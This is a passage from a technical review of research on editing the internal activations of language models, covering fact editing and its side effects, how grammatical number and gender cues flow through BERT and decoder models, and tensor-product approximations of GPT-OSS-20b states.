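Essence is a more informative measure of side effects because it concerns the edited person or thing. The researchers had the model continue a prompt such as "London Bridge is" with and without the edit, then compared the two texts using tf-idf similarity, which gives most weight to shared words that are uncommon elsewhere. Replacing the name altogether scores 7.5, a useful low point, and stating the fact in the prompt scores 40.5. REMEDI scores 24.8, about halfway between them. The results for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B are similar, at 28 and 29 for REMEDI and 39 and 41 for the prompt.

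The gap probably overstates REMEDI's disadvantage. Stating the fact in the prompt fails for about a fifth of the facts, and in those cases the model goes on describing the same thing as before. A successful edit should change the text wherever the new fact is relevant. The scores also come from randomly sampled text, so even two unedited runs would differ. ROME and fine-tuning score only slightly higher than REMEDI, which suggests that editing the weights can also change other facts about the subject.

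The size of REMEDI's vector may explain some of the lost essence. On CounterFact, the vector is much longer than the state it is added to, and the edited state is sometimes more than twice as long as the original. After rescaling, the state's original content is therefore much weaker. The choice of layer may matter too. An edit at layer 1 comes before the layers that add the subject's attributes, so it can change which subject's attributes they add.

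### Damage or inference?

When Hernandez and colleagues edited Leonhard Euler's field of activity to opera, GPT-J continued "Leonhard Euler is" with a description of an opera composer who was born in Venice and studied in Rome. The real Euler was a mathematician from Basel. When they stated the new fact in the prompt instead of making the edit, GPT-J still described a mathematician.

Composing operas doesn't require being born in Italy, and someone who knows where Euler came from has no reason to move his birthplace when his profession changes. GPT-J described Euler well before the edit. Italy would be a sensible guess for someone who knew only that a man composed operas in the eighteenth century, so the Venice claim looks like an inference from the new fact, made after the old facts had lost their influence. Hernandez and colleagues view the output more favorably, noting that it loses some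 of Euler's identity but is consistent with the association between opera and Italy.

Other outputs are harder to justify. After an edit that changed the origin of Wiener schnitzel to Japan, GPT-J described the dish as a Japanese anime series. An edit that made Munich the twin city of London led to the statement that London is a city in Munich.

A further experiment tested whether REMEDI's extra changes generally follow such associations. It added features to common nouns, such as "made of metal" to "olive", and measured the probability of other features. The data came from a survey in which people listed the features of 541 things.

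| Features tested | Fact stated in the prompt | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|
| associated with the new feature | +0.4 | +7.1 |
| original features of the thing | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| unrelated | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The numbers are average changes in probability, in percentage points. The model assigned a higher probability to a metal olive being shiny, and the probabilities of unrelated features barely changed. The average change for original features was small, but individual changes went in both directions, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Some of those changes are reasonable, since a metal olive isn't edible. But the probabilities of the original features also matched people's judgments of the object less closely, with the correlation falling from 0.26 to 0.19.

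A test has to specify in advance which facts should change if it is to separate damage from inference. *RippleEdits*, a benchmark from 2023, does this for weight edits, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) applies it to activation steering. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model's answer about the sibling's profession should change too, but its answer about Prince's mother should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for an edit to the president of the United States, where the first lady should change but the capital and the currency should not.

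Such lists still involve a choice. If Prince's new sibling is a full sibling, the two must have the same mother, so either his mother or the sibling's has to change. In the test, Prince's mother stays the same. This is sensible because the edit concerns his sibling, but it isn't logically required.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing one fact in a hierarchy correctly changes the facts that depend on it. Suppose an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to Turkey. Its region should change from Eastern to Western Asia, while its continent should remain Asia. The researchers edited only the lowest relation, between Tokyo and its country. At every layer, they added the direction for the new category to the state at the name's last token and subtracted the direction for the old one.

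In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit made the new category more probable than the old one in 56 percent of cases, averaged over five subject areas, compared with 0.14 percent for random directions of the same length. Predictions about higher categories correctly changed or stayed the same in some cases, but success varied between models and subject areas. An edit to one relation can therefore have reasonable consequences that the experimenter did not specify, but it does not do so reliably.

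### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A stricter question is whether one attribute can change while all the others stay fixed. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this with five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The largest set has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, including country, language and continent.

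Each test edits a subspace at the last token of a name. If $h$ is the state for Paris and $h'$ the state for Tokyo, the edited state is

$$\tilde h = h + R^\top R\,(h' - h)$$

where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. This copies Tokyo's coordinates along those directions and leaves the rest of the state for Paris alone. If the directions carry the continent and nothing else, "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia", and "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French".

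Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, express this requirement in a single formula. Let $q$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and let $\gamma$ be 1 if the prompt asks about the edited attribute and 0 otherwise. The edited model should then give

$$\tau = \gamma\, q(\text{Tokyo}) + (1-\gamma)\, q(\text{Paris})$$

Huang and colleagues report the percentage of cases in which the edited attribute takes the new value (the cause score) and how often, also as a percentage, the other attributes keep their original values (the isolation score). The disentanglement score is the average of the two. The table gives the best disentanglement scores for Llama 2 7B over all layers, tested on new names or on new prompts.

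| What the edit replaces | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| a subspace trained to change the attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| a subspace trained to change it and keep the others | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Distributed alignment search produces the two trained subspaces by adjusting their directions until the swap has the desired effect on the model's answers.

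An edit that does nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the target attribute but would also never disturb another. Replacing the whole state scores lower than that, and the best method scores only 10 to 16 points higher. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. Language could be separated from continent, but country could not be separated from language, nor latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause is probably the model's states rather than a particular method. Separation also improved with depth, with the isolation score for a city's country rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Early edits, such as REMEDI's at layer 1, are therefore at a disadvantage, although REMEDI adds a vector instead of swapping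 a subspace.

RAVEL's scoring treats every change in another attribute as an error, even when the change is a reasonable inference. An edit that moves Paris to Japan gets a full score only if Paris stays in Europe. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which introduces a type of sparse autoencoder and reports an isolation score of 0.65, describes a similar goal, in which Paris moves to Japan and people there still speak French. The language could plausibly stay the same if only the borders moved, but a city in Japan can't also be in Europe. RAVEL therefore measures whether a model's attributes can be separated, and a high score doesn't mean that the edited facts are consistent with each other.

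### Newer tests of isolation

*MIB* (2025), a broad benchmark for interpretability methods, keeps the same basic test. It includes RAVEL's cities, with country, continent and language as the attributes. Half the prompts ask about the edited attribute and half about another. Swapping the whole state at the city's last token fails this test completely because it also changes the other attributes.

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the last token is always the right place to edit. Their method trains a second network to choose the positions and the subspace, given a description such as "the country of a city". In one example with Llama 3 8B, it edits the last token of "Vienna", and the model then places Vienna in France. HyperDAS achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time. The researchers warn that such a flexible search might add information to the model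 instead of finding what is already there, and they restricted the design to reduce that risk.

A more recent test shows how an average score can mislead. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained RAVEL's best method to isolate the language attribute of cities in Llama 3.1 8B. On new data, swapping the subspace it found between inputs gave the right result for only 14.3 percent of pairs. The researchers then drew a graph connecting two inputs if the swap worked in both directions, and searched it for groups in which almost every pair was connected.

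Li and colleagues found groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps within a group worked about 98 percent of the time, but swaps between cities with different languages usually failed. Success within a group is weak evidence that the edit can change a city's language, because a swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change it. Li and colleagues conclude that training for isolation had reduced the subspace to a few coarse language groups. The edit left other attributes unchanged partly because it had lost much of its ability to change the language.

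### Birth years and other numbers

Country and language are correlated, which could explain why they are hard to separate. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are given in degrees, so the difficulty of separating them may come from the form of the answer. Experiments on numeric facts support this.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions that track quantities such as birth year, population and elevation. For each property, they collected the states at the last token of 1,000 names, along with the number the model gave when asked. They used partial least squares regression to find the few directions in the states that best predict the model's answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions explained 91 percent of the variance in birth years.

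To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added different amounts of one direction at a time and asked the model for the property again. For the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, the model's answer moved in steps from 1880 to 2012. Its answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, with sudden jumps. These edits were larger than REMEDI's, covering five layers and up to four positions. Those positions often included the main verb or the last token of the prompt, so the results don't show that editing at the name alone is enough to change the answer.

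The main measure was a rank correlation between the amount added and the number in the answer. A value of 1 means the answer never moves in the wrong direction as the edit grows. The researchers repeated the test for properties they had not meant to change.

| Model | Intended property | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller model, the side effects were almost as consistent as the intended effect. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model's directions may partly represent "small" and "large" in general, and that the larger model may also have more specific ones.

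Birth-year edits in the 13-billion-parameter model changed the year of death with a correlation of 0.68, and some of this is reasonable. Popper's death in 1994 is still possible if his birth is moved to 1929, but not if it is moved to 2012. Such inferences can't explain the average over all pairs of properties, because many pairs are unrelated, such as a person's birth year and a town's elevation. Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a side effect of a few years can score as high as one of several decades.

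### The same text with and without an edit

Side effects are harder to identify when a model writes freely. Models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so two texts can differ even if the edit did nothing. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) removes this source of difference by using the same random numbers with and without the edit.

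Their method relies on a standard way of sampling. For each possible token $w$, the program draws a random number $u(w)$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the model's score $\ell(w)$. It then picks the token with the highest sum:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \left[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\right]$$

This samples each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is now in $u$, and the edit affects only $\ell$.

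| Token | Random number | Unedited score | Sum | Edited score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.3 | 2.0 | **2.3** | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| "Rome" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | **2.8** |

The unedited model outputs "Paris" and the edited one outputs "Rome", and only the edit can have caused the difference. With a weaker edit that lowered the score of "Paris" to 1.8, the model would still output "Paris". If each run used new random numbers, two samples from the unedited model would differ 39 percent of the time.

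The random numbers used to sample an existing text are usually unknown. Ravfogel and colleagues draw them from the values that could have produced the text, so that the word in the text always has the highest sum. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) instead reuses the numbers from the original run. In either case, the result depends on the sampling method. A different method could give each word the same probability as the first method does and still produce a different edited text.

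The experiments covered weight edits, steering and additional training, none of which changed only the state for one name. One weight edit made GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome, and another made it place koalas in New Zealand. The researchers gave the edited and unedited models the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences unrelated to either fact. The models' continuations still differed by about 10 to 15 percent, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The other interventions changed the text more.

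The researchers also examined 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the edit, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome and the rest still in Paris. Fresh samples might mention Rome more often, since reusing the random numbers that produced "Paris" tends to make it more likely again. Other details changed along with the city. In one text, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. A pope is a reasonable founder for a museum in Rome, but the new location gives no reason to change the date.

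The same method could improve REMEDI's essence score by removing differences due to sampling, but the two texts would still diverge after the first changed word. Comparing the two models' predictions on one fixed text avoids both problems.

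## Where is grammatical number held between subject and verb?

Grammatical number is easier to edit in isolation than facts, whose attributes overlap, as country and language do. It has only two values, the sentence supplies it, and the choice between "is" and "are" shows whether an edit has changed it. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the model gets the number from "author" and uses it to choose "is" five words later. The model could keep this information at "author" until then or copy it to words in between.

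### Finding the number subspace

Hao and Linzen found the number subspace by training linear classifiers one after another on BERT's states, which gave up to eight directions. They trained the classifiers on 4,000 states taken from the main subjects of sentences, balanced between singular and plural.

Eight directions don't contain all the information about number that a classifier can find. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed directions until no classifier could recover the number of BERT's nouns, which took between 17 and 70 directions depending on the layer. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) point out a drawback of adding directions: later ones are less closely connected to the property, and all 768 together would be the whole state.

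The edit subtracts $\alpha$ times each coordinate, so a coordinate $\lambda$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\lambda$. For example, if a singular subject has the coordinate 0.8 along one of the directions, the edit changes it to $0.8(1-\alpha)$.

| $\alpha$ | New coordinate | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | number erased |
| 2 | −0.8 | number reversed |
| 3 | −1.6 | reversed and doubled |
| 5 | −3.2 | reversed and four times as strong |

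Changing the sign works only if singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. If plural subjects had a coordinate of 0.8 and singular ones 0, the edit would move plural subjects to −0.8 and leave singular ones at 0.

Hao and Linzen hid the main verb, made the edit, and counted how often BERT gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy near 50 percent would suggest that the edit had erased number, while accuracy near zero would suggest that the edit had reversed it. The effect was largest with eight directions and $\alpha = 5$. Smaller values gave a weaker version of the same pattern.

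### The subject alone or every position

Without an edit, BERT chose the right verb in 91.7 percent of the test sentences. When Hao and Linzen edited every position after layer 8, it chose the right verb in 15.4 percent. When they edited only the subject's position, it still chose the right verb in 57.5 percent.

The 57.5 percent result is an average over two kinds of sentence, so it is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" carries the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the embedded verb "admires" is also singular, so it is a redundant cue.

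When no other word in the sentence repeated the subject's number, editing the subject alone in any layer from 0 (the starting vectors) to 6 brought accuracy close to zero by reversing the verb's number, as did editing every position. With such a redundant cue, editing the subject alone had no effect.

Editing both "author" and "admires" had no effect either. Hao and Linzen conclude that a redundant cue causes BERT to spread number over more positions. That can't fully explain why the edit fails in the earliest layers. Before the first layer, only "author" and "admires" carry the subject's number, so an edit that truly reversed both would leave no singular copy.

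A likely reason is that the directions came from nouns and don't capture number in verbs. Lasri and colleagues found evidence that nouns and verbs encode number differently. Erasing directions learned from verbs did no harm at the subject noun, and erasing directions learned from nouns did no harm at the hidden verb. They didn't test embedded verbs such as "admires", but their results make it plausible that the edit there was incomplete. The global edit succeeded at layer 8, which shows that by then the noun directions captured number at enough positions to control the verb.

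### The last layers

From layer 10 on, the noun directions stopped working, even when the edit covered every position. Hao and Linzen then trained new classifiers on states at the hidden verb's position. When they used directions from these classifiers to edit that position after layer 12, the model got only 7.6 percent of the verbs right.

This position is expected, because BERT predicts a hidden word from that word's final state. The more informative finding is that a few directions were enough to reverse the choice. They must differ from the noun directions, since the failed global edit had covered the same position. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the main experiment on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

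### When number moves from noun to verb

Lasri and colleagues traced the same movement in sentences from Wikipedia, which are more varied than the other experiment's templates. They erased grammatical number at one position after one layer and measured how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell.

| Layer | At the subject noun | At the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 27–32 | 0–4 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
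| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Erasing an equal number of random directions had almost no effect after layer 0. The noun's state thus matters in the early layers and the verb's state in the late ones. But at layer 8, neither edit causes a drop of more than 4 points. The model can still choose the right verb after losing number at either position, so at this depth each position must be able to substitute for the other, or other positions must hold copies. Hao and Linzen found the same thing at layer 8 with a different edit, which worked much better when applied to every position than to the subject alone.

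The table also shows why finding where a classifier can detect number isn't enough. By layer 7, a classifier could recover most of the number information from the hidden verb's state, yet erasing it there made no difference, presumably because attention in the remaining layers supplied it again.

To find how number information travels from the noun to the verb, Lasri and colleagues set some attention weights to zero without scaling up the others. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect. Over several layers, blocking the hidden verb's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 percent, while blocking every token's attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40 percent, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. This suggests that much of the information reached the verb through other words.

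The 40 percent may include some damage unrelated to number. Blocking all attention to the noun also removes the other words' access to its meaning and its role in the sentence, and the model may need both to identify the subject. The modest effect of blocking the direct link is the firmer result, because it shows that the model usually had another way to get the number.

### What the edit leaves alone

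An edit to every position could reverse the verb's number by doing widespread damage. Hao and Linzen's perplexity test is evidence against this. The edit did not raise perplexity on number-neutral words (all words except nouns and verbs), while edits along random directions raised perplexity 52.8-fold.

The comparison matched the number of directions but not necessarily the size of the edit. If a state's coordinate is 0.1 along a number direction and 2 along a random one, then with $\alpha = 5$ the first changes by 0.5 and the second by 10. Number-neutral words may have small coordinates in the number subspace because they have little number to represent, so some of the 52.8-fold increase may come from larger random edits. The unchanged perplexity is still good evidence of selectivity, but it covers only number-neutral words. An edit could still change which verb or noun the model predicts,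 and not only whether it is singular or plural.

### Why earlier edits had smaller effects

Two studies from 2021 had already edited states to change agreement, but their edits changed the model's choices much less. Hao and Linzen interpret such results as showing that linear directions were only a small part of how the models represented the features studied. Differences between the experiments explain at least some of the difference in effect.

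Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT's representation of whether a word is inside a relative clause, not its representation of number. In "The skater the officers love is happy", BERT has to recognize that "is" lies outside the relative clause "the officers love" and must agree with "skater". The researchers trained classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using only sentences with past-tense verbs so that verb number couldn't affect the directions the classifiers learned. They then edited the masked verb's state as if the verb were inside the clause, which should make it agree with "officers".

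They used eight directions and a strength of 4. In their notation, a strength of 1 flips a coordinate's sign and keeps its size, so a strength of 4 turns 0.8 into −3.2, as $\alpha = 5$ does in Hao and Linzen's formula. If 0.8 already has the desired sign, their edit turns it into 3.2 instead.

The probability of the wrong verb form, as a share of the probability of both forms, started at 8 percent. An edit at layer 7 raised it the most, by 14 percentage points. The opposite edit, which marked the verb more clearly as outside the clause, lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement because BERT was already right in 95 percent of cases. Among the sentences BERT originally got wrong, this edit lowered the probability by up to 16 points, and some versions of it corrected up to 30 percent of the sentences.

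The pattern of these changes supports the intended explanation. The edit had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and editing random subspaces didn't produce the expected pattern. Only edits in layers 5 to 8 worked as predicted, although a classifier could recognize the clause with over 90 percent accuracy in every layer after the starting vectors. At strengths of 6 and especially 8, the edit also increased errors in sentences it should not have affected, which suggests that very large edits lose their selectivity.

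This was a harder task than reversing number because the edit left "singular" in place and changed a cue to which noun the verb should agree with. The edit also covered only one position, so information about the clause remained intact at the other words.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied number in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, but they changed only one neuron at a time. They replaced its value with the one it would have if the subject had the opposite number. Suppose, as an extreme case, that singular and plural states differ along one direction spread evenly over 768 entries. Swapping one entry then moves the state only 1/768 of the way from singular to plural. Real neurons differ in importance, but this test will still show only weak effects for a property spread over many of them.

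An edit can also have a positive effect by their measure while the right verb remains more probable than the wrong one. The measure is the relative change in the wrong verb's probability divided by the right verb's. If an edit raises this ratio from 0.01 to 0.02, the effect is 1, but the right verb is still 50 times as probable.

Erasing a property can't have as large an effect as reversing it either, because a model without the information should still be right about half the time if both answers are equally common. The table compares the three BERT experiments.

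| Experiment | Edit | Position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | clause membership reversed | hidden verb | error probability up 14 points |
| Lasri and colleagues | number erased | hidden verb | accuracy down 33 points |
| Hao and Linzen | number reversed | all positions | accuracy down 76 points |

The effects grow as the edit gets closer to reversing all copies of the subject's number. The experiments also used different sentences and measures, so comparing them can't show how much each difference in design contributed.

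### Agreement in decoders

In "The athlete confuses", a decoder predicts the verb at the subject's position, so attention doesn't need to move the subject's number. In "The mother behind the cars approves", the decoder predicts the verb at "cars", so attention has to move the number there from "mother".

Finlayson and colleagues found a corresponding difference in several sizes of GPT-2 and in Transformer-XL, another decoder. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effect of changing single neurons grew steadily towards the last layers. When even one adverb separated them, the effect peaked at layer 0 and in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. The researchers interpret these patterns as two mechanisms. The reach rules alone would produce part of the difference for edits at the subject, because an edit there can't reach a separate prediction position once no attention layers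 remain. In XLNet, which was trained on many different word orders, the pattern was similar whether or not the two words were adjacent.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced the route more exactly in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer decoder. They replaced the activations of neurons and attention heads with those from "The keys to the cabinet" and, separately, with averages. In the fully trained model, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main channel for number, and the information passed through that head along a single direction. The same components worked for other sentence structures and for sentences from Wikipedia.

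This route is much more concentrated than the one in BERT, where blocking direct attention from verb to noun reduced performance by only about 10 percent. But the two studies used different kinds of sentences as well as different types of model. In "The key to the cabinet", only the subject itself shows its number, whereas natural Wikipedia sentences often contain other clues.

In a small experiment, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on agreement sentences without those redundant cues. In three of four training runs, blocking the single attention link from verb to subject in the later layer reduced accuracy to about 50 percent. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the earlier layer, and the model failed only when the links in both layers were blocked.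 The result shows that one link can be enough, but it doesn't show that larger models usually depend on one, because a model this small has few alternative routes.

The route can also change while behaviour stays almost the same. Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement was 99.0 percent after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8 percent at the end. Yao and colleagues found that two attention heads carried grammatical number early in training and a third head later carried it instead. Accounting for at least half the effect took 42 neurons at the subject at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. A site found in one version of a model therefore may not be the right one to edit in a later version.

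### Copies that cause errors

Decoders also spread number to words that don't need it. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to follow individual features through the six-layer Pythia-70m. Only features at three positions substantially affected a distant verb: the subject, the token right after it, and the last token before the verb. Some of the information went directly from the subject to the last token, and some went through the token after the subject.

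One plural feature nevertheless appeared throughout the clause that followed a plural subject, and it can interfere with other verbs during the model's normal operation. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular because it belongs to "mother", but the state at "mother" also contains the plural feature from "boys". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed that feature at "mother", the model favoured singular verbs more strongly, and much of the interference disappeared.

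The study also found that singular and plural aren't always represented symmetrically. Almost all the number features in the words' starting vectors were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones, so singular seems to be the model's default. The researchers tested this by swapping one feature's values between singular and plural versions of a sentence. The table shows what share of the difference in verb choice the strongest feature accounted for in sentences with a relative clause before the main verb.

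| Model | Plural feature lowered | Plural feature raised |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, making a plural subject act as singular was easier than the reverse. Llama showed the opposite, so the direction of the asymmetry varies by model. An edit that works well in one direction may fail in the other, and an average over both would hide this.

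*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) provides a decoder counterpart to the edit with $\alpha = 2$. It studied agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It used derivatives, rather than trained classifiers, to find a single axis in the last token's state that controls the choice between singular and plural verbs. Reflecting the newest token's state across this axis during text generation reversed agreement with little disruption to other words.

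The low disruption is partly due to a filter. Before each edit, the method ran the model normally and added up the probabilities of "is", "are", "was" and "were". If the total was too low, it made no edit, so the filter prevented changes to most other words. The method edits activations at the point where the model is about to choose the verb, so it doesn't have to find every earlier copy of the subject's number.

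### Several cues to gender

Ordinary text often contains redundant cues, and models don't use them all equally. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, studied this with short Wikipedia biographies. One introduces Ron Masak as an actor and then refers to him as "he". The model has to predict a later "his", and the first name, last name, "actor" and "he" all count as cues. The researchers compared texts with two to six cues and kept only those where the model predicted the pronoun correctly.

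They measured each cue's influence in two ways. Value Zeroing showed how much the cue contributed to the state used for the prediction. For the second measure, they changed every cue in a copy of the text to the opposite gender. They then replaced one cue's value vector at one layer of the original run with the vector from that copy, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

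By both measures, BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Additional training on the task strengthened the difference. To check whether names were responsible, the researchers removed the last name and replaced the first name with "he" or "she", and Value Zeroing still gave the same pattern. The one exception was GPT-2's predictions in texts with only two cues, where the first mattered more. Those cues were the person's first and last names, and a last name is weak evidence of gender.

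GPT-2 relies on the last cue, but it may also use the earlier ones. In a decoder, the state at "he" can already contain information from "Ron" and "actor". The value vector taken from the altered text may therefore carry opposite-gender information from every cue up to that point, which would make the last word look more important than it is. In BERT, each cue can draw on all the others, so this explanation doesn't predict a stronger effect at either end of the text.

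The experiment used the small standard versions of two models from 2018 and 2019. GPT-2 predicted the right pronoun in only 67 percent of cases before the additional training and 78 percent after it. The cues always agreed until the researchers changed one, so the results show which single cue has the most influence, but not which gender the model would predict if half the cues indicated the other gender.

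## Are words stored locally while sentence structure is spread across tokens?

Grammatical number is a property of single words, but a sentence's meaning also depends on how its words are arranged. McCoy and colleagues edited both the words and their arrangement in the activations of OpenAI's open-weight decoder GPT-OSS-20b. Some edits replace a word, while others move a word to a different role, such as making "clever" describe the lawyer instead of the doctor. They made each edit first at every token it should affect and then at only one token.

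### States as sums of words and roles

If a state simply added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same state. Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, avoid this by combining each word with its role before adding:

$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first vector by every entry of the second, giving a table of products. $W$ and $b$ convert the sum of these tables into a vector of the same length as the state.

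Suppose that "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the word vectors alone would give (3, 4) for both.

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles and trained the vectors, $W$, and $b$ separately for each layer to approximate GPT-OSS's states. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense, or as questions. They then replaced the model's states with the approximations at every layer and input token. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

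In that best set, each state holds its own word and all the words before it. Roles that limited a state to its own word did worse on all six tasks, so the states must contain information about other words too. They might not contain every earlier word, because an approximation can succeed even if it includes more information than the model's states do.

### Turning a spy into an astronaut

Because the approximation is a sum, an experimenter can edit one part of it. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the edit at token $j$ is

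$$\tilde h_j = h_j - W(f_{\text{spy}} \otimes r_j) + W(f_{\text{astronaut}} \otimes r_j)$$

The role $r_j$ consists of the place of the edited word, which is always the subject noun, and the place of the token whose state is changing. The vectors to subtract and add therefore differ from token to token.

| Token | Subtract | Add |
|---|---|---|
| The | nothing | nothing |
| spy | "spy" as subject, held at the subject | "astronaut" as subject, held at the subject |
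| helped | "spy" as subject, held at the verb | "astronaut" as subject, held at the verb |
| the | "spy" as subject, held at the object's article | "astronaut" as subject, held at the object's article |
| poet | "spy" as subject, held at the object | "astronaut" as subject, held at the object |
| . | "spy" as subject, held at the full stop | "astronaut" as subject, held at the full stop |

Changing a word's role works similarly. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit subtracts "polite" as an adjective of the object and adds it as an adjective of the subject.

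McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 cases of each. GPT-OSS gave the answer that fitted the edited input in 90.3 percent of cases on average. The table shows some of the results.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| a number in a sum changes, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| a letter in a Python list changes | 99% |
| a program calls a different function | 95% |
| two numbers in a sum trade places | 97.8% |
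| a letter moves from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| an adjective moves from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| a prepositional phrase moves in the same way | 89.2% |
| a relative clause moves in the same way | 95.8% |

Most of these are above the overall average, so some other kinds must have worked less well. In these examples, the full edit changed a role about as reliably as it changed a word.

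### One token or all of them

When McCoy and colleagues edited only the target token, changing a word still worked almost as well as before, but accuracy fell substantially for edits that changed a role. They describe this comparison in the paper's main text without giving figures. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word's token and distributes structure more widely.

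The result on words doesn't rule out copies in other tokens. The approximations cover every layer, including the starting vectors, and replacing a word's starting vector has the same effect as typing another word. If the model recomputes the later tokens after such an edit, attention will carry "astronaut" to them and update any copies. The edit would then succeed however important those copies are. A stricter test would start editing at a middle layer, after "spy" has reached the other tokens, and keep those tokens' states fixed.

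The starting vector for "polite" identifies the word but doesn't mark it as part of the subject or the object. GPT-OSS also uses position only when it compares queries and keys, rather than adding position vectors to its states. After an edit at "polite" alone, attention in every layer still treats the word as directly before "tourists", so the other tokens can go on computing the old structure. The contrast between words and roles may partly reflect where each kind of information enters the model, not only where the model holds it later.

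A role also involves more than one word. If "polite" no longer describes the tourists, the states at both "tourists" and "economists" may have to change. If an edit at one token fails, one token is too few, but two or three might be enough. Editing only "polite", "economists" and "tourists" would help show whether the role is stored at those few tokens or spread over the whole sentence.

The choice of words also matters, because every word in the test sentences was a single token. A name such as "Space Needle" takes several tokens, so even the identity of the thing it names can't be stored at one token from the start.

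### Sentence structure or word order?

Moving an adjective to another noun changes both its grammatical role and its position in the sentence, so a successful edit could be changing either. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with pairs of sentences. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth, and from describing the object of "behind" to describing the object of "recognizes". In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move shifts its position identically but reverses the grammatical change.

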